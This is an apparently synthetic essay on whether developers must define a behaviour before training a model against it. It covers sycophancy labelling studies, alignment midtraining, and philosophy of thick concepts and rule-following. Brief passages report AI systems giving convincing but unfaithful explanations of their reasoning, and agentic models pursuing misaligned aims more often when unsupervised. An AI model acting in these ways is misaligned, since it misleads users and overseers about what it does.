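# Defining a Behaviour Before Calling It Undesirable: Descriptions, Concepts and Examples in Specifying Model Values

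## What it means to define a behaviour before judging it

To teach an AI model that a behaviour is bad, someone first has to define the behaviour. The models here are language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and their developers want them not to lie, flatter users or help with crimes. The claim that definition must come first has three readings, each of which requires something different.

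On the definition reading, the requirement applies to people, and a developer needs a written definition before anyone can label. A label marks a behaviour or piece of text as undesirable or acceptable. A description uses words or examples to pick out a behaviour without yet saying whether it is good or bad, and a definition is one kind of description.

According to the representation reading, a model cannot avoid or refuse a behaviour unless it has a representation of it, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that lets it tell cases of the behaviour from other cases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention the worry that a model might need to know undesired material to refuse requests for it, but report an experiment on medical text that counts against this worry.

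The examples reading concerns the teaching. However good the written rule, nobody can convey a norm without examples of what it governs.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. She may recognise flattery the moment she hears it and be unable to define it. This counts against the definition reading but not the representation reading, since something in her head evidently distinguishes flattery from a sincere compliment. A judge may apply a new statute to a kind of case she has never met, which counts against only the examples reading. "Need" can also mean either that something is impossible otherwise or only that it goes worse, and most experiments test the weaker meaning.

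Researchers can measure recognition, the ability to sort new cases correctly with or without a stated definition. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, showed exchanges between users and models to two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience and asked whether each reply contained excessive praise. The teachers had a definition of praise but none of "excessive". Their answers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.581, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers' labels averaged 0.454, while the two researchers who did the original labelling reached 0.742 with each other. The teachers could therefore recognise excessive praise moderately well without being told what counts as excessive. The researchers' higher agreement is probably due in part to the understanding they had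 built up while designing the study, which gives some support to the weaker version of the definition reading.

The same study defines excess praise exactly, as max(0, P − W), where P is the praise in the reply and W is the praise the situation warrants. W rises with V − E, where V is the quality of what the user contributed and E is the quality one would expect of that user. The researchers took the general shape of the formula from the psychology of praise. They finished the definition only after the labelling, by fitting the formula's parameters, including how steeply W rises, to labels that people had already given.

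### Where descriptions and labels enter training

A language model acquires its values over several stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, it learns to predict text. That text includes novels with flatterers in them, etiquette books and complaints about toadies, so descriptions of flattery are mixed with condemnations of it, and few of the writers had a model in mind. A developer's own labels can enter at this stage through filtering, in which a classifier marks documents or tokens (the word-like fragments in which a model processes text) as undesirable and the developer removes them. The labels affect which text the model learns from, but the model never sees the labels themselves.

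*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter, but notes that the term has no standard definition. Training for frontier models now includes such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), but developers have published little about how they build it. Much of midtraining has nothing to do with values. For example, the recipe in that paper uses up to 500 billion tokens to prepare models for work as software agents.

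*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training on documents that look like ordinary pretraining text but contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence the model's later behaviour. This is the stage at which a developer can deliberately give the model a description of a behaviour. The documents could in principle explain only what false praise is, but in practice they tend to include a judgement of it as well, and often the reasons for that judgement.

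Such documents can determine which value a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a small model on different explanations of the same taste in cheese, one appealing to affordability and the other to American values. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed the taste and fitted either value. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed pro-American political positions.

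Post-training shapes how the model responds to users, and here it mainly uses demonstrations and a preference model. Demonstrations are conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer wishes. Each is an example implicitly labelled "acceptable", usually with no indication of which feature earned the label. The preference model is a second model trained to score responses. Raters compare two replies, A and B, and the preference model learns a score r for each, such that the probability of raters preferring A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The developer then uses the score as the reward when training the assistant. The preference model receives only the text of the replies and their rankings. If the raters worked from a description of the behaviour, it normally stays in their instructions.

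Developers who call a behaviour undesirable may not have defined it first. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, divides the developer's work into an idea, a detailed specification and a trainable encoding, and observes that Anthropic's early work on human feedback skipped the detailed specification. Crowd workers rated replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the company kept to those two broad terms. This example is enough to refute the strong claim that developers always define a behaviour before judging it, but it doesn't show how well the ratings captured what anyone at the company had in mind.

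A specification, or spec, is a written document that says how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's published *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic uses its constitution at various points in training, partly as a source of synthetic data. An earlier Anthropic method, described in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his weblog, converts a written description into training labels. The model reads a list of character traits, writes several replies to a message, and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. The rankings are then used to train a preference model. *SpecAlign* (2026) automates a similar conversion because it considers the manual process slow, brittle and expensive.

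### Ten replies, two definitions

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop flattering people and gives ten replies to two teams of raters. One team uses the definition "false praise", and the other uses "praise nobody asked for".

| | The user wanted | The reply contains | False praise | Praise nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Peru | The answer | | |
| 2 | An opinion of a weak poem | "Masterful" | flattery | |
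| 3 | An opinion of a good poem | "This is strong", with two suggestions | | |
| 4 | A bug fixed in tidy code | The fix, and a remark that the code is tidy | | flattery |
| 5 | A graceful letter translated | The translation, and a compliment on the letter's grace | | flattery |
| 6 | A muddled essay checked for spelling | Corrections, and "a brilliant argument" | flattery | flattery |
| 7 | A recipe, after mentioning a first marathon | "Finishing a marathon takes real grit", then the recipe | | flattery |
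| 8 | A faulty proof checked | The fault | | |
| 9 | A careful report summarised | The summary, and a remark that the report is careful | | flattery |
| 10 | Feedback on a weak business plan | Its weak points | | |

The first team finds two cases of flattery and the second finds five, and they disagree about half the replies. Suppose that, to train a preference model, the developer turns each set of labels into comparisons in which every acceptable reply beats every flattering one. This is a simplification, since raters normally compare replies to the same request. The "false praise" labels give 2 × 8 = 16 comparisons and the "praise nobody asked for" labels give 5 × 5 = 25. Eight pairs of replies appear in both sets, and four of them are in the opposite order. Reply 2 loses to replies 4, 5, 7 and 9 under "false praise" but beats all four under "praise nobody asked for".

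The two preference models therefore reward different behaviour, though both developers could truthfully say they had trained against flattery. An assistant trained against the false-praise scores can still tell programmers, unprompted, that their code is tidy when it is. An assistant trained against the unasked-praise scores will learn to drop such remarks, but its labels don't discourage it from calling a bad poem masterful if the poet asks.

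A definition can cover too much, cover too little, or leave cases undecided. "Praise nobody asked for" covers too much because it includes the praise for the marathon runner, and too little because it leaves out the praise for the bad poet. "False praise" leaves cases undecided. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum and are told they have done great work. The compliment suits the child and is excessive for the engineer, but the definition gives a rater no way to tell whether it is false. Researchers sometimes choose a broad definition deliberately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts exaggerated praise of the user whether or not it is genuine, which suits an experiment that needs clean cases. Using the same definition to label training data could also penalise compliments that users had earned.

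Sycophancy, the researchers' term for flattery and undue agreement by models, is a real case close to the invented example. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to behaviours as different as giving in to a user's factual error and softening criticism. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice.

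Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic, and 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, on a scale where 1 would mean complete consistency, while the average over all the experts reached 0.960. The group therefore has a stable ordering of the behaviours, but any one member is a poor guide to it. This counts partly against the definition reading, because the experts condemned sycophancy without first agreeing on what it was. It also supports that reading, because a developer who hired a handful of them as raters, and gave them only the word, would get labels that depended heavily on whom she had hired.

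A dictionary would not have helped much in defining sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected dictionary entries for the word, several of which make insincerity part of its meaning. They then had people rate chatbot conversations on items drawn partly from those entries. The items about sincerity and naturalness produced such erratic statistical results that the researchers dropped them, and the finished scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers of a transcript may be unable to judge a chatbot's sincerity. If so, no rater could apply a definition that depends on insincerity, even if it matched ordinary usage.

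### Defining, representing and recognising

Correct labels do not guarantee that the model has learned the intended concept. In the invented example, the two replies marked as false praise are also the only two containing superlatives, "masterful" and "brilliant". A preference model that penalised superlatives would reproduce the false-praise team's labels perfectly, but it would also penalise a reply that accurately called a proof brilliant. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. They cite a real image classifier that had attached the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. More varied examples would expose the mistake, and examining the model's internal activity might too. Rewriting the definition of a wolf would not help unless the new wording changed the training data.

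A model can state a rule without following it. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then on sample decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the sample decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced that figure to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model were still similar in how much of the charter they could state and how often they endorsed it. A developer who checked only whether the model knew the charter would have missed the change in its decisions.

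For these reasons, a finding about one reading often has no bearing on another. Records of how people label can show whether raters managed without a written definition, but not what a model trained on their labels represents. Researchers can test whether a model represents a concept with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity. A successful probe for flattery would not show whether anyone had to define flattery first, or whether the model uses the pattern when it writes a reply. Filtering experiments bear on the representation reading, but they can be hard to interpret because deleting text about a subject removes descriptions and examples together. Testing the examples reading requires separating the two. Baines and colleagues did this by replacing demonstrations of two of the charter's rules in the midtraining documents with the same amount of text describing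 models that obeyed those rules.

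## Philosophical arguments on whether description comes before judgement

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare's account of evaluative words supports defining a behaviour before judging it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what the word applies to, from its evaluative meaning, which is used to commend or condemn it. The evaluative meaning is primary in "good" but secondary in "tidy" and "industrious", since a person who hears that a room is tidy learns a good deal about the room whether or not she cares for tidiness.

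Hare was a non-cognitivist who thought moral judgements mainly express attitudes or prescriptions, which, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false. If attitudes detect nothing in the world, the description alone has to settle which acts a word applies to. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates this with an example from Allan Gibbard, a later non-cognitivist. When members of a tribe called the Kumi see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude first that the act is "gopa" and then that they should glory in it. A visitor who had learned only the first step could predict every use of "gopa" and still find the practice revolting.

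On Hare's account, we can always in principle define a behaviour before judging it, but the account does not require this. A child can learn the word "rude" from her parents' scoldings, picking up the description and the attitude together, and may never be able to state either.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 against separating description from judgement, on the grounds that some descriptions already carry a judgement. Anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, she argued, cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. Hare replied that, by the same reasoning, anyone who grants that a man is a native of Germany would have to accept that he is a "kraut", along with the contempt that the slur expresses. People who feel no such contempt say "German". Hare conceded that English seldom has a neutral equivalent for words like "rude",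 but he thought that one was possible, and that a tone of voice or quotation marks could make the word neutral in the meantime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* answers him with an example of Foot's. Someone who hates the word "prune" and says "dried plum" is still eating prunes, so a speaker's refusal to use a word does not show that the word does not apply.

Hare's division is most convincing for words whose values a speaker rejects. A person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display, see nothing wrong with it, and decline to call it lewd. A neutral substitute for "cruel" is harder to find.

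### Thick concepts and the outsider

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" for ideas such as treachery, brutality and courage. A thick concept is "guided by the world", because whether it applies depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because it usually gives someone a reason to do or avoid something. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate something but barely describe it.

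John McDowell had already argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that nobody can always pull the two sides apart. For "cruel", the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that "cruel" divides into a neutral description and a condemnation, and that the description fits exactly the acts that competent speakers call cruel.
2. Then someone could learn the description alone, and could sort new acts as those speakers do and catch their mistakes, with no idea why they mind cruelty.
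3. Nobody could do that.
4. So "cruel" does not divide in this way.

The argument depends on its third step. McDowell supports it by imagining an outsider to a close-knit moral community who does not understand what its members admire in some virtue. The outsider can memorise the acts they have praised so far, but has no basis for classifying a new one. Croom tests a neutral definition of "courageous" as strength and determination in the face of conflict. It fits a man who is determined to read in peace in a hospital and slaps the crying babies to quieten them. One could add that the determination must be appropriate, but then only someone able to judge what is appropriate could apply the definition.

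The same is true of cruelty. Defining it as "causing pain" would count dentists as cruel. "Causing needless pain" excludes them, but whoever applies that definition must make a value judgement about which pain was worth causing. The formula for excess praise in the previous section also requires a value judgement, since it subtracts the praise that a situation *warrants*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes a way around the argument. Water is H₂O, although nobody could have discovered this by reflecting on the meaning of "water". Cruelty might likewise have an equivalent neutral description that people who use the concept don't know, and an outsider who found it could correctly identify cruel acts. To rule this out, McDowell needs the stronger claim, known as shapelessness, that the acts called cruel share no pattern visible to someone who does not grasp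 the point of calling them cruel. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are indivisible is committed to shapelessness.

The third step rests on intuition, and even its supporters qualify it. Williams accepted the argument but allowed that an anthropologist could learn to predict the use of "chaste" if she grasped in imagination what its users saw in chastity. She would not have to think unchastity bad. So if the argument succeeds, a learner has to understand other people's judgements but does not have to share them.

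The argument also does not show that a thick word has only one part. Suppose "rude" means *bad for causing offence by indicating lack of respect*. An outsider who knew only the part about offence might misapply the word, because badness also helps to decide where it applies. The two parts would still be distinct. *Disentangling the thick concept argument* (2007) makes the related objection that the argument assumes too much about what a non-cognitivist has to believe.

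Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, none of them peculiar to evaluation, explain the missing pattern. One such factor may be context. How offensive a remark must be to count as rude varies with the company, but how high a building must be to count as tall also varies with the city, and "tall" is not a moral word. If Väyrynen is right, the failure to find a neutral definition of "cruel" is weak evidence that judgement has shaped the description.

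### What people learn from a limited number of cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) replied to shapelessness with an argument about learning. A person hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, and can then recognise new cruel acts. She cannot have memorised cases she had never met, so the best explanation, they argue, is that she has picked up something the old and new cases have in common, however complicated.

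Opponents of Jackson, Pettit and Smith can cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, who denied that all the things we call games must have something in common. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, a defence of shapelessness, puts the dispute in symbols. Suppose the only games are G1, G2, G3 and G4. G1 and G2 share feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3, but no feature belongs to all four. Wittgenstein called such overlapping similarities family resemblance. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that each game has F1, F2 or F3, and that this is also a pattern.

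Counting "F1 or F2 or F3" as something the games have in common may look like cheating, since the members of any collection have in common that they are on the list of its members. Unlike a list, though, the disjunction can apply to a game that nobody has yet played. But suppose someone invents a fifth game with a feature F4 and none of the other three. A learner who had inferred "F1 or F2 or F3" from the first four games would reject it, whereas most people would probably see at once that it was a game. What they learned must have been wider than the disjunction. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, because they infer from people's success with new cases that a pattern exists and do not claim to know what it is.

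Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, in which case someone should have managed to write it down. But people can learn patterns they can't state. Native English speakers say "a big old red barn" and never "a red old big barn", though few of them could state the rule. Tsu makes a stronger objection, that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people acquire a pattern too complicated to articulate. Formal models of learning address this question.

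Jackson, Pettit and Smith also rely on what they regard as a platitude, that words apply to things because of how the things are. If two acts were alike in every neutral respect, one could not be cruel and the other not. This guarantees some function from neutral facts to verdicts, but the function could be an endless list with no pattern to learn. Their example suggests how complicated it might be. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think the act wrong. If we then hear that breaking it saved a life, we think it right, and if we hear that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again. Someone using a checklist on which "broke a promise" always counted the same way would reach wrong verdicts, so a learner has to pick up how the facts combine.

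McDowell and his critics could each be partly right, because a pattern can exist without every learner being able to find it. A child learning the word "cruel" winces when she sees someone suffer and gets angry when someone else enjoys the suffering. These reactions may let her see that mocking a stammerer and pulling the wings off flies are both cruel. She has then learned a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith maintain, and whether an act fits it depends on facts about the act. A learner with none of her reactions might still fail to find the pattern in the same cases.

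If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a learner could pick up the concept of cruelty from enough varied examples, without a definition or an explanation of why cruelty is bad. If McDowell is right, a learner given only neutral accounts of acts, each labelled cruel or not cruel, would reproduce the labels it had seen but misjudge unfamiliar acts. It would have a better chance if the examples also recorded the excuses, apologies and protests that followed, since these are evidence of what the word is for. The disagreement therefore matters less in practice when the examples include such detail.

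Neither side offers much support for the definition reading. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer a pattern that perhaps nobody can write down, and McDowell denies that a neutral pattern exists. The reply by Jackson, Pettit and Smith supports the representation reading, at least for people, because someone who sorts new cases correctly must have something in her head that responds to what those cases share.

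### Going on in the same way

McDowell's argument draws on a more general difficulty about learning from cases, which Wittgenstein raised in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

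His answer is consistent with everything he saw. The teacher meant the nth number to be 2n. The pupil followed a rule that gives 2n for the first 500 numbers and 4n − 1000 after that. Both rules give the same numbers up to 1000. If the teacher had continued the examples to 2000, another rule would have matched hers up to that point and differed just after it, so no finite list of cases determines how to go on.

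A definition does not remove the difficulty. If the teacher explains that she meant "add 2 every time", the pupil may take "add 2" to mean what she would call "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". She can explain "add" in other words, but the pupil could misinterpret those too.

McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, argues that we naturally think of understanding as a kind of contract, in which learning what a word means obliges a person to apply it in certain ways later. The rule-following problem threatens this view. McDowell defends Wittgenstein's reply that grasping a rule need not involve interpreting it. People who have had similar training and respond to it alike simply go on to apply the rule, and their grasp of it shows in what they do.

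McDowell used this against Hare's side of the debate. Nothing outside the shared practice keeps people consistent even when they add 2, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a neutral feature do so for "cruel". Defenders of neutral descriptions may believe in such a feature because they feel that speakers couldn't use "cruel" consistently without it. The argument removes that motive, but it doesn't prove that no such feature exists.

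The difficulty also shows why the definition reading must have exceptions. If people needed a definition before they could apply any word, they would first need definitions of the words in that definition, and so on without end. They must therefore be able to apply some words without one. The difficulty weakens the examples reading too. A person probably needs practice with examples of something before she can follow a rule, but not necessarily examples of what that rule governs, since she can follow a new instruction made up of familiar words.

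### Settled and open cases in law

People who write legal rules cannot foresee every case. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a now-standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a core of settled cases from a penumbra of doubtful ones, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called the resulting uncertainty open texture.

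He gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot anticipate every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not anticipate. Those who made the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but they may never have considered whether to give up some of it for children with electric toy cars. When such a child arrives, an official has to weigh her pleasure against the other visitors' quiet to decide whether her toy counts as a vehicle. In this case, the judgement comes first and completes the description.

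Hart also compared teaching by rule with teaching by example. A father can tell his son that every man must take off his hat on entering a church, or he can take off his own hat and say that this is the right way to behave. A boy given only the example must work out which details matter, such as whether he has to use the same hand or put the hat under the seat. The spoken rule makes it clear that these details don't matter, but it has doubtful cases too, and Hart concluded that the difference in certainty between the two methods is smaller than it first appears.

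Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, objected that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. In his example, some local patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant for it. Fuller's point resembles McDowell's, since someone who didn't know the rule's purpose would misapply it. But his example shows only that an apparently settled case can turn out to be open. The word "vehicle" alone still settles the case of a motorist who wants to take a short cut through the park.

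Hart's account allows for a partial definition, in which a community describes a behaviour well enough to decide most cases before anyone has judged them individually, and leaves the rest until they arise. A community that required a complete definition before making any rule would never make a rule.

### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

Nelson Goodman described a procedure in which neither the definition nor the verdict comes first. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he wrote that we justify rules of inference by amending a rule if it produces an inference we are unwilling to accept, and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls adopted the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which rules and verdicts agree. He started from judgements that people make calmly and confidently,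 such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and looked for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we may revise either one.

Suppose a woman who disapproves of flattery first defines it as false praise. She then remembers telling a nervous host that a dull dinner was delicious. She could accept that she flattered him, but she thinks she was only being kind, so she amends the definition to "false praise that serves the speaker". The new definition excludes a courtier who praises the king all day in the hope of promotion but means every word. She can decide that he is not a flatterer, or drop the requirement that the praise be false. Her definition and her verdicts have each changed because of the other, and she needed a rough idea of flattery to collect the cases that she used to improve it.

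Richard Brandt objected that agreement among beliefs is worth little if the beliefs had no credibility to begin with. A consistent bigot could make his principles and verdicts agree perfectly. Rawls had already described a wider form of the procedure, in which people also test their views against rival moral theories and the arguments for them. This makes complacency harder but doesn't rule it out, and two careful people may still reach different conclusions. Brandt's objection concerns whether the outcome is justified, and it doesn't challenge the claim that people can reach a workable definition by going back and forth.

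Someone who has only examples can carry out half of this procedure, drawing a principle from the verdicts he has seen. If he has to treat every verdict as correct, he will make the principle fit the mistaken ones too. To carry out the other half, he must be allowed to conclude that an example was wrongly labelled, and he needs a reason for thinking so that does not come from the example itself.

### An argument against fixed specifications

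Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies related arguments to AI. He claims that no fixed statement of values, whether a set of written principles or a learned reward model, is enough by itself for robust alignment. A robustly aligned system, in his sense, keeps the same commitments when it gains abilities, meets situations unlike its training, or acquires tools. He sees three difficulties.

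David Hume observed that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. When a rater prefers reply A to reply B, she may be expressing a moral conviction or a passing whim, or she may have misunderstood the replies. The record of her choice is the same in each case, and on Spizzirri's view, more such records would not settle what she *ought* to have chosen.

Another argument comes from Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each a number, which is impossible if some values cannot be ranked against each other. A developer can keep several objectives and discard only the options that another option beats or equals on every objective. But to act, the system must still choose among the options that are left.

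The remaining difficulty is that a widely used AI system changes the world for which its developers wrote its values. In Spizzirri's example, developers train a system to be transparent by explaining its reasoning clearly, and it later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect its internal processing. "Transparency" could then mean giving clear explanations or giving ones that reflect the system's processing, and the developers had no reason to choose between these when they wrote the specification. This is another instance of open texture, but here the system itself produces the cases that the term does not settle.

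Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices helps only if those choices reflect compatible values, and keeping several objectives helps only if their meanings stay the same.

He does not conclude that developers should stop writing specifications, and he accepts fixed ones for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring. He says a specification becomes a problem when the process it governs can no longer revise it. He considers regular retraining inadequate because the system still optimises for a fixed target between revisions. He wants an "open specification", in which both the system's aims and the concepts it uses to interpret them can change through continuing interaction with people.

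Spizzirri thinks the strongest objection is that "open specification" is only a name for a solution nobody has. I think a critic would do better to reply that the difficulties he raises also apply to open specifications.

 

Spizzirri admits that an open system would still have to choose between values with no common measure, that openness does not close Hume's gap, and that whatever regime people use to monitor such a system could itself become fixed. Children, too, receive only facts about what adults approve and punish, yet they acquire norms. Hume's gap limits what follows logically from the facts, but it does not by itself limit what a learner can pick up from them. Spizzirri can answer that children stay in contact with people who correct them, but then continuing correction is what matters, and that is possible with a fixed text too. Courts, for example, have long decided open cases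 under statutes whose wording stayed the same.

His empirical evidence does not settle the question. He cites *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), in which models with tools and some autonomy pursued misaligned aims, and reports that they did so far more often than in supervised evaluations. But he also says that all the dominant training methods produce closed systems, so the finding includes no open system for comparison. He says that a closed system that stayed robustly aligned as its abilities grew and its circumstances changed would refute him. He leaves the design and testing of an open system to later papers in a planned series of six.

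## Formal models of learning values and rules from examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith left open how people could learn a pattern too complicated to put into words. Researchers try to answer this with formal models of learning. They have to state what the learner assumes at the start, what evidence it receives and what counts as success, so readers can check which of these the result depends on.

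One group of models deals with inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer sees the actions and works out the rewards, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program receives rewards and works out how to act. For example, someone who notices that a friend never eats spinach at home can infer that he dislikes it and predict that he will leave it on his plate in a restaurant, without either of them having to define anything.

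The method fails if the observer misunderstands how the other person sees the situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane may conclude she wants a bicycle to hit her. They use the term "construal" for the simplified picture of a task that a person uses to plan. People leave details out of their construals to save effort, and this pedestrian has left out the lane.

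### Inferring what people want and what they believe

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard whose only entrance is through a building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who thinks she knows how to get to the bakery concludes that she likes fast food.

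The model describes such a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, and its dynamics T, which give the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, representing how much the person values it. The observer sees a trajectory ζ, which lists the states the person passed through and the actions she took, and uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each reward function is:

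P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here P(R) is the probability the observer gave to R beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with those wants would have acted as she did. The observer calculates P(ζ | R) by multiplying the probabilities of her individual actions, assuming that she plans almost optimally and knows the true dynamics T.

Rane and colleagues drop the assumption that she knows T. They let her plan with construed dynamics T̃, and the observer infers both unknowns at once:

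P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose Alice goes out for coffee in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Suppose also that anyone choosing between two places she thinks she can reach picks her favourite nine times in ten.

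| Alice prefers | She knows that some buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| The bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who uses the first formula considers only the two rows in which Alice knows about the buildings, and favours fast food by 9 to 1. An observer who uses the second formula and starts with equal probabilities for all four rows adds up the two rows for each preference. The totals are 0.909 for the bakery and 0.181 for fast food, so this observer favours the bakery by about 5 to 1.

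If the observer hadn't seen the trip to the open bakery, the second formula would give odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of fast food, because an Alice who dislikes the bakery and an Alice who can't find a way in would behave alike on the other two trips. Reasoning about beliefs doesn't help much until the observer sees a case where the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

### How large the error can be

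Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the damage, which they take from earlier work by Viano and colleagues. They compare two learners who watch the same person and then act in the real task. One takes account of her construal and the other assumes that she plans with the true dynamics. The gap between the total rewards they earn satisfies

gap ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

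Rmax is the largest absolute reward that a single action can bring. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 arriving t steps from now is worth γᵗ. The mismatch for a given state and action is the sum of the sizes of the differences between the true and construed probabilities of each possible next state. If a door opens 95% of the time and the person's construal puts it at 90%, the probabilities of it opening and staying shut are each off by 0.05, so the mismatch is 0.1.

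With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and a largest mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A small error about how the world works could therefore reduce the learner's total reward by up to nine-tenths of that maximum. With γ = 0.5, the same mismatch could reduce it by at most 0.2 out of a possible 2. The error can do more damage when the distant future counts for more, because its effects have longer to build up.

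An upper bound of this kind shows that the error can be large, but not whether it is. The gap would be zero if the person were mistaken only about a door that nobody needed to use. Rane and colleagues describe the bound as tight, meaning that some tasks reach it, but such tasks may be rare.

The bound is also uninformative about Alice. She gives probability 0 to getting through a door that in fact always lets people through, so the mismatch is 2, the highest possible. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 180, though nobody can earn more than 10 in the task. Cases like hers have to be tested to find evidence that the mistake matters.

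### The maze experiments

The researchers did this with simulated walkers in three gridworlds, which are simple mazes made of squares. A pink square and a yellow square represented the bakery and the restaurant. Three-by-three blue blocks stood in the way, but some contained light blue squares, or "notches", that a walker could pass through. Half of the walkers understood notches, and the rest treated every block as solid. Each walker also preferred either pink or yellow, which made four kinds of walker. Each kind went through all three mazes, producing twelve trajectories.

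The two inference methods did equally well on walkers who understood notches. The difficult case was the walker who preferred pink but did not understand notches, and reached the pink square in only one maze out of three. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink, while the reward-only method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow.

The researchers then showed replays of the same trajectories to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70% identified the preference correctly, and in the other three, between 98% and 99% did. Their answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only method. Each correlation uses only four points, one for each kind of walker, so the difference between them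 is weak evidence about how people reason. The instructions had told participants that notches are hard to see and that a walker who overlooked them might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this information when given it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

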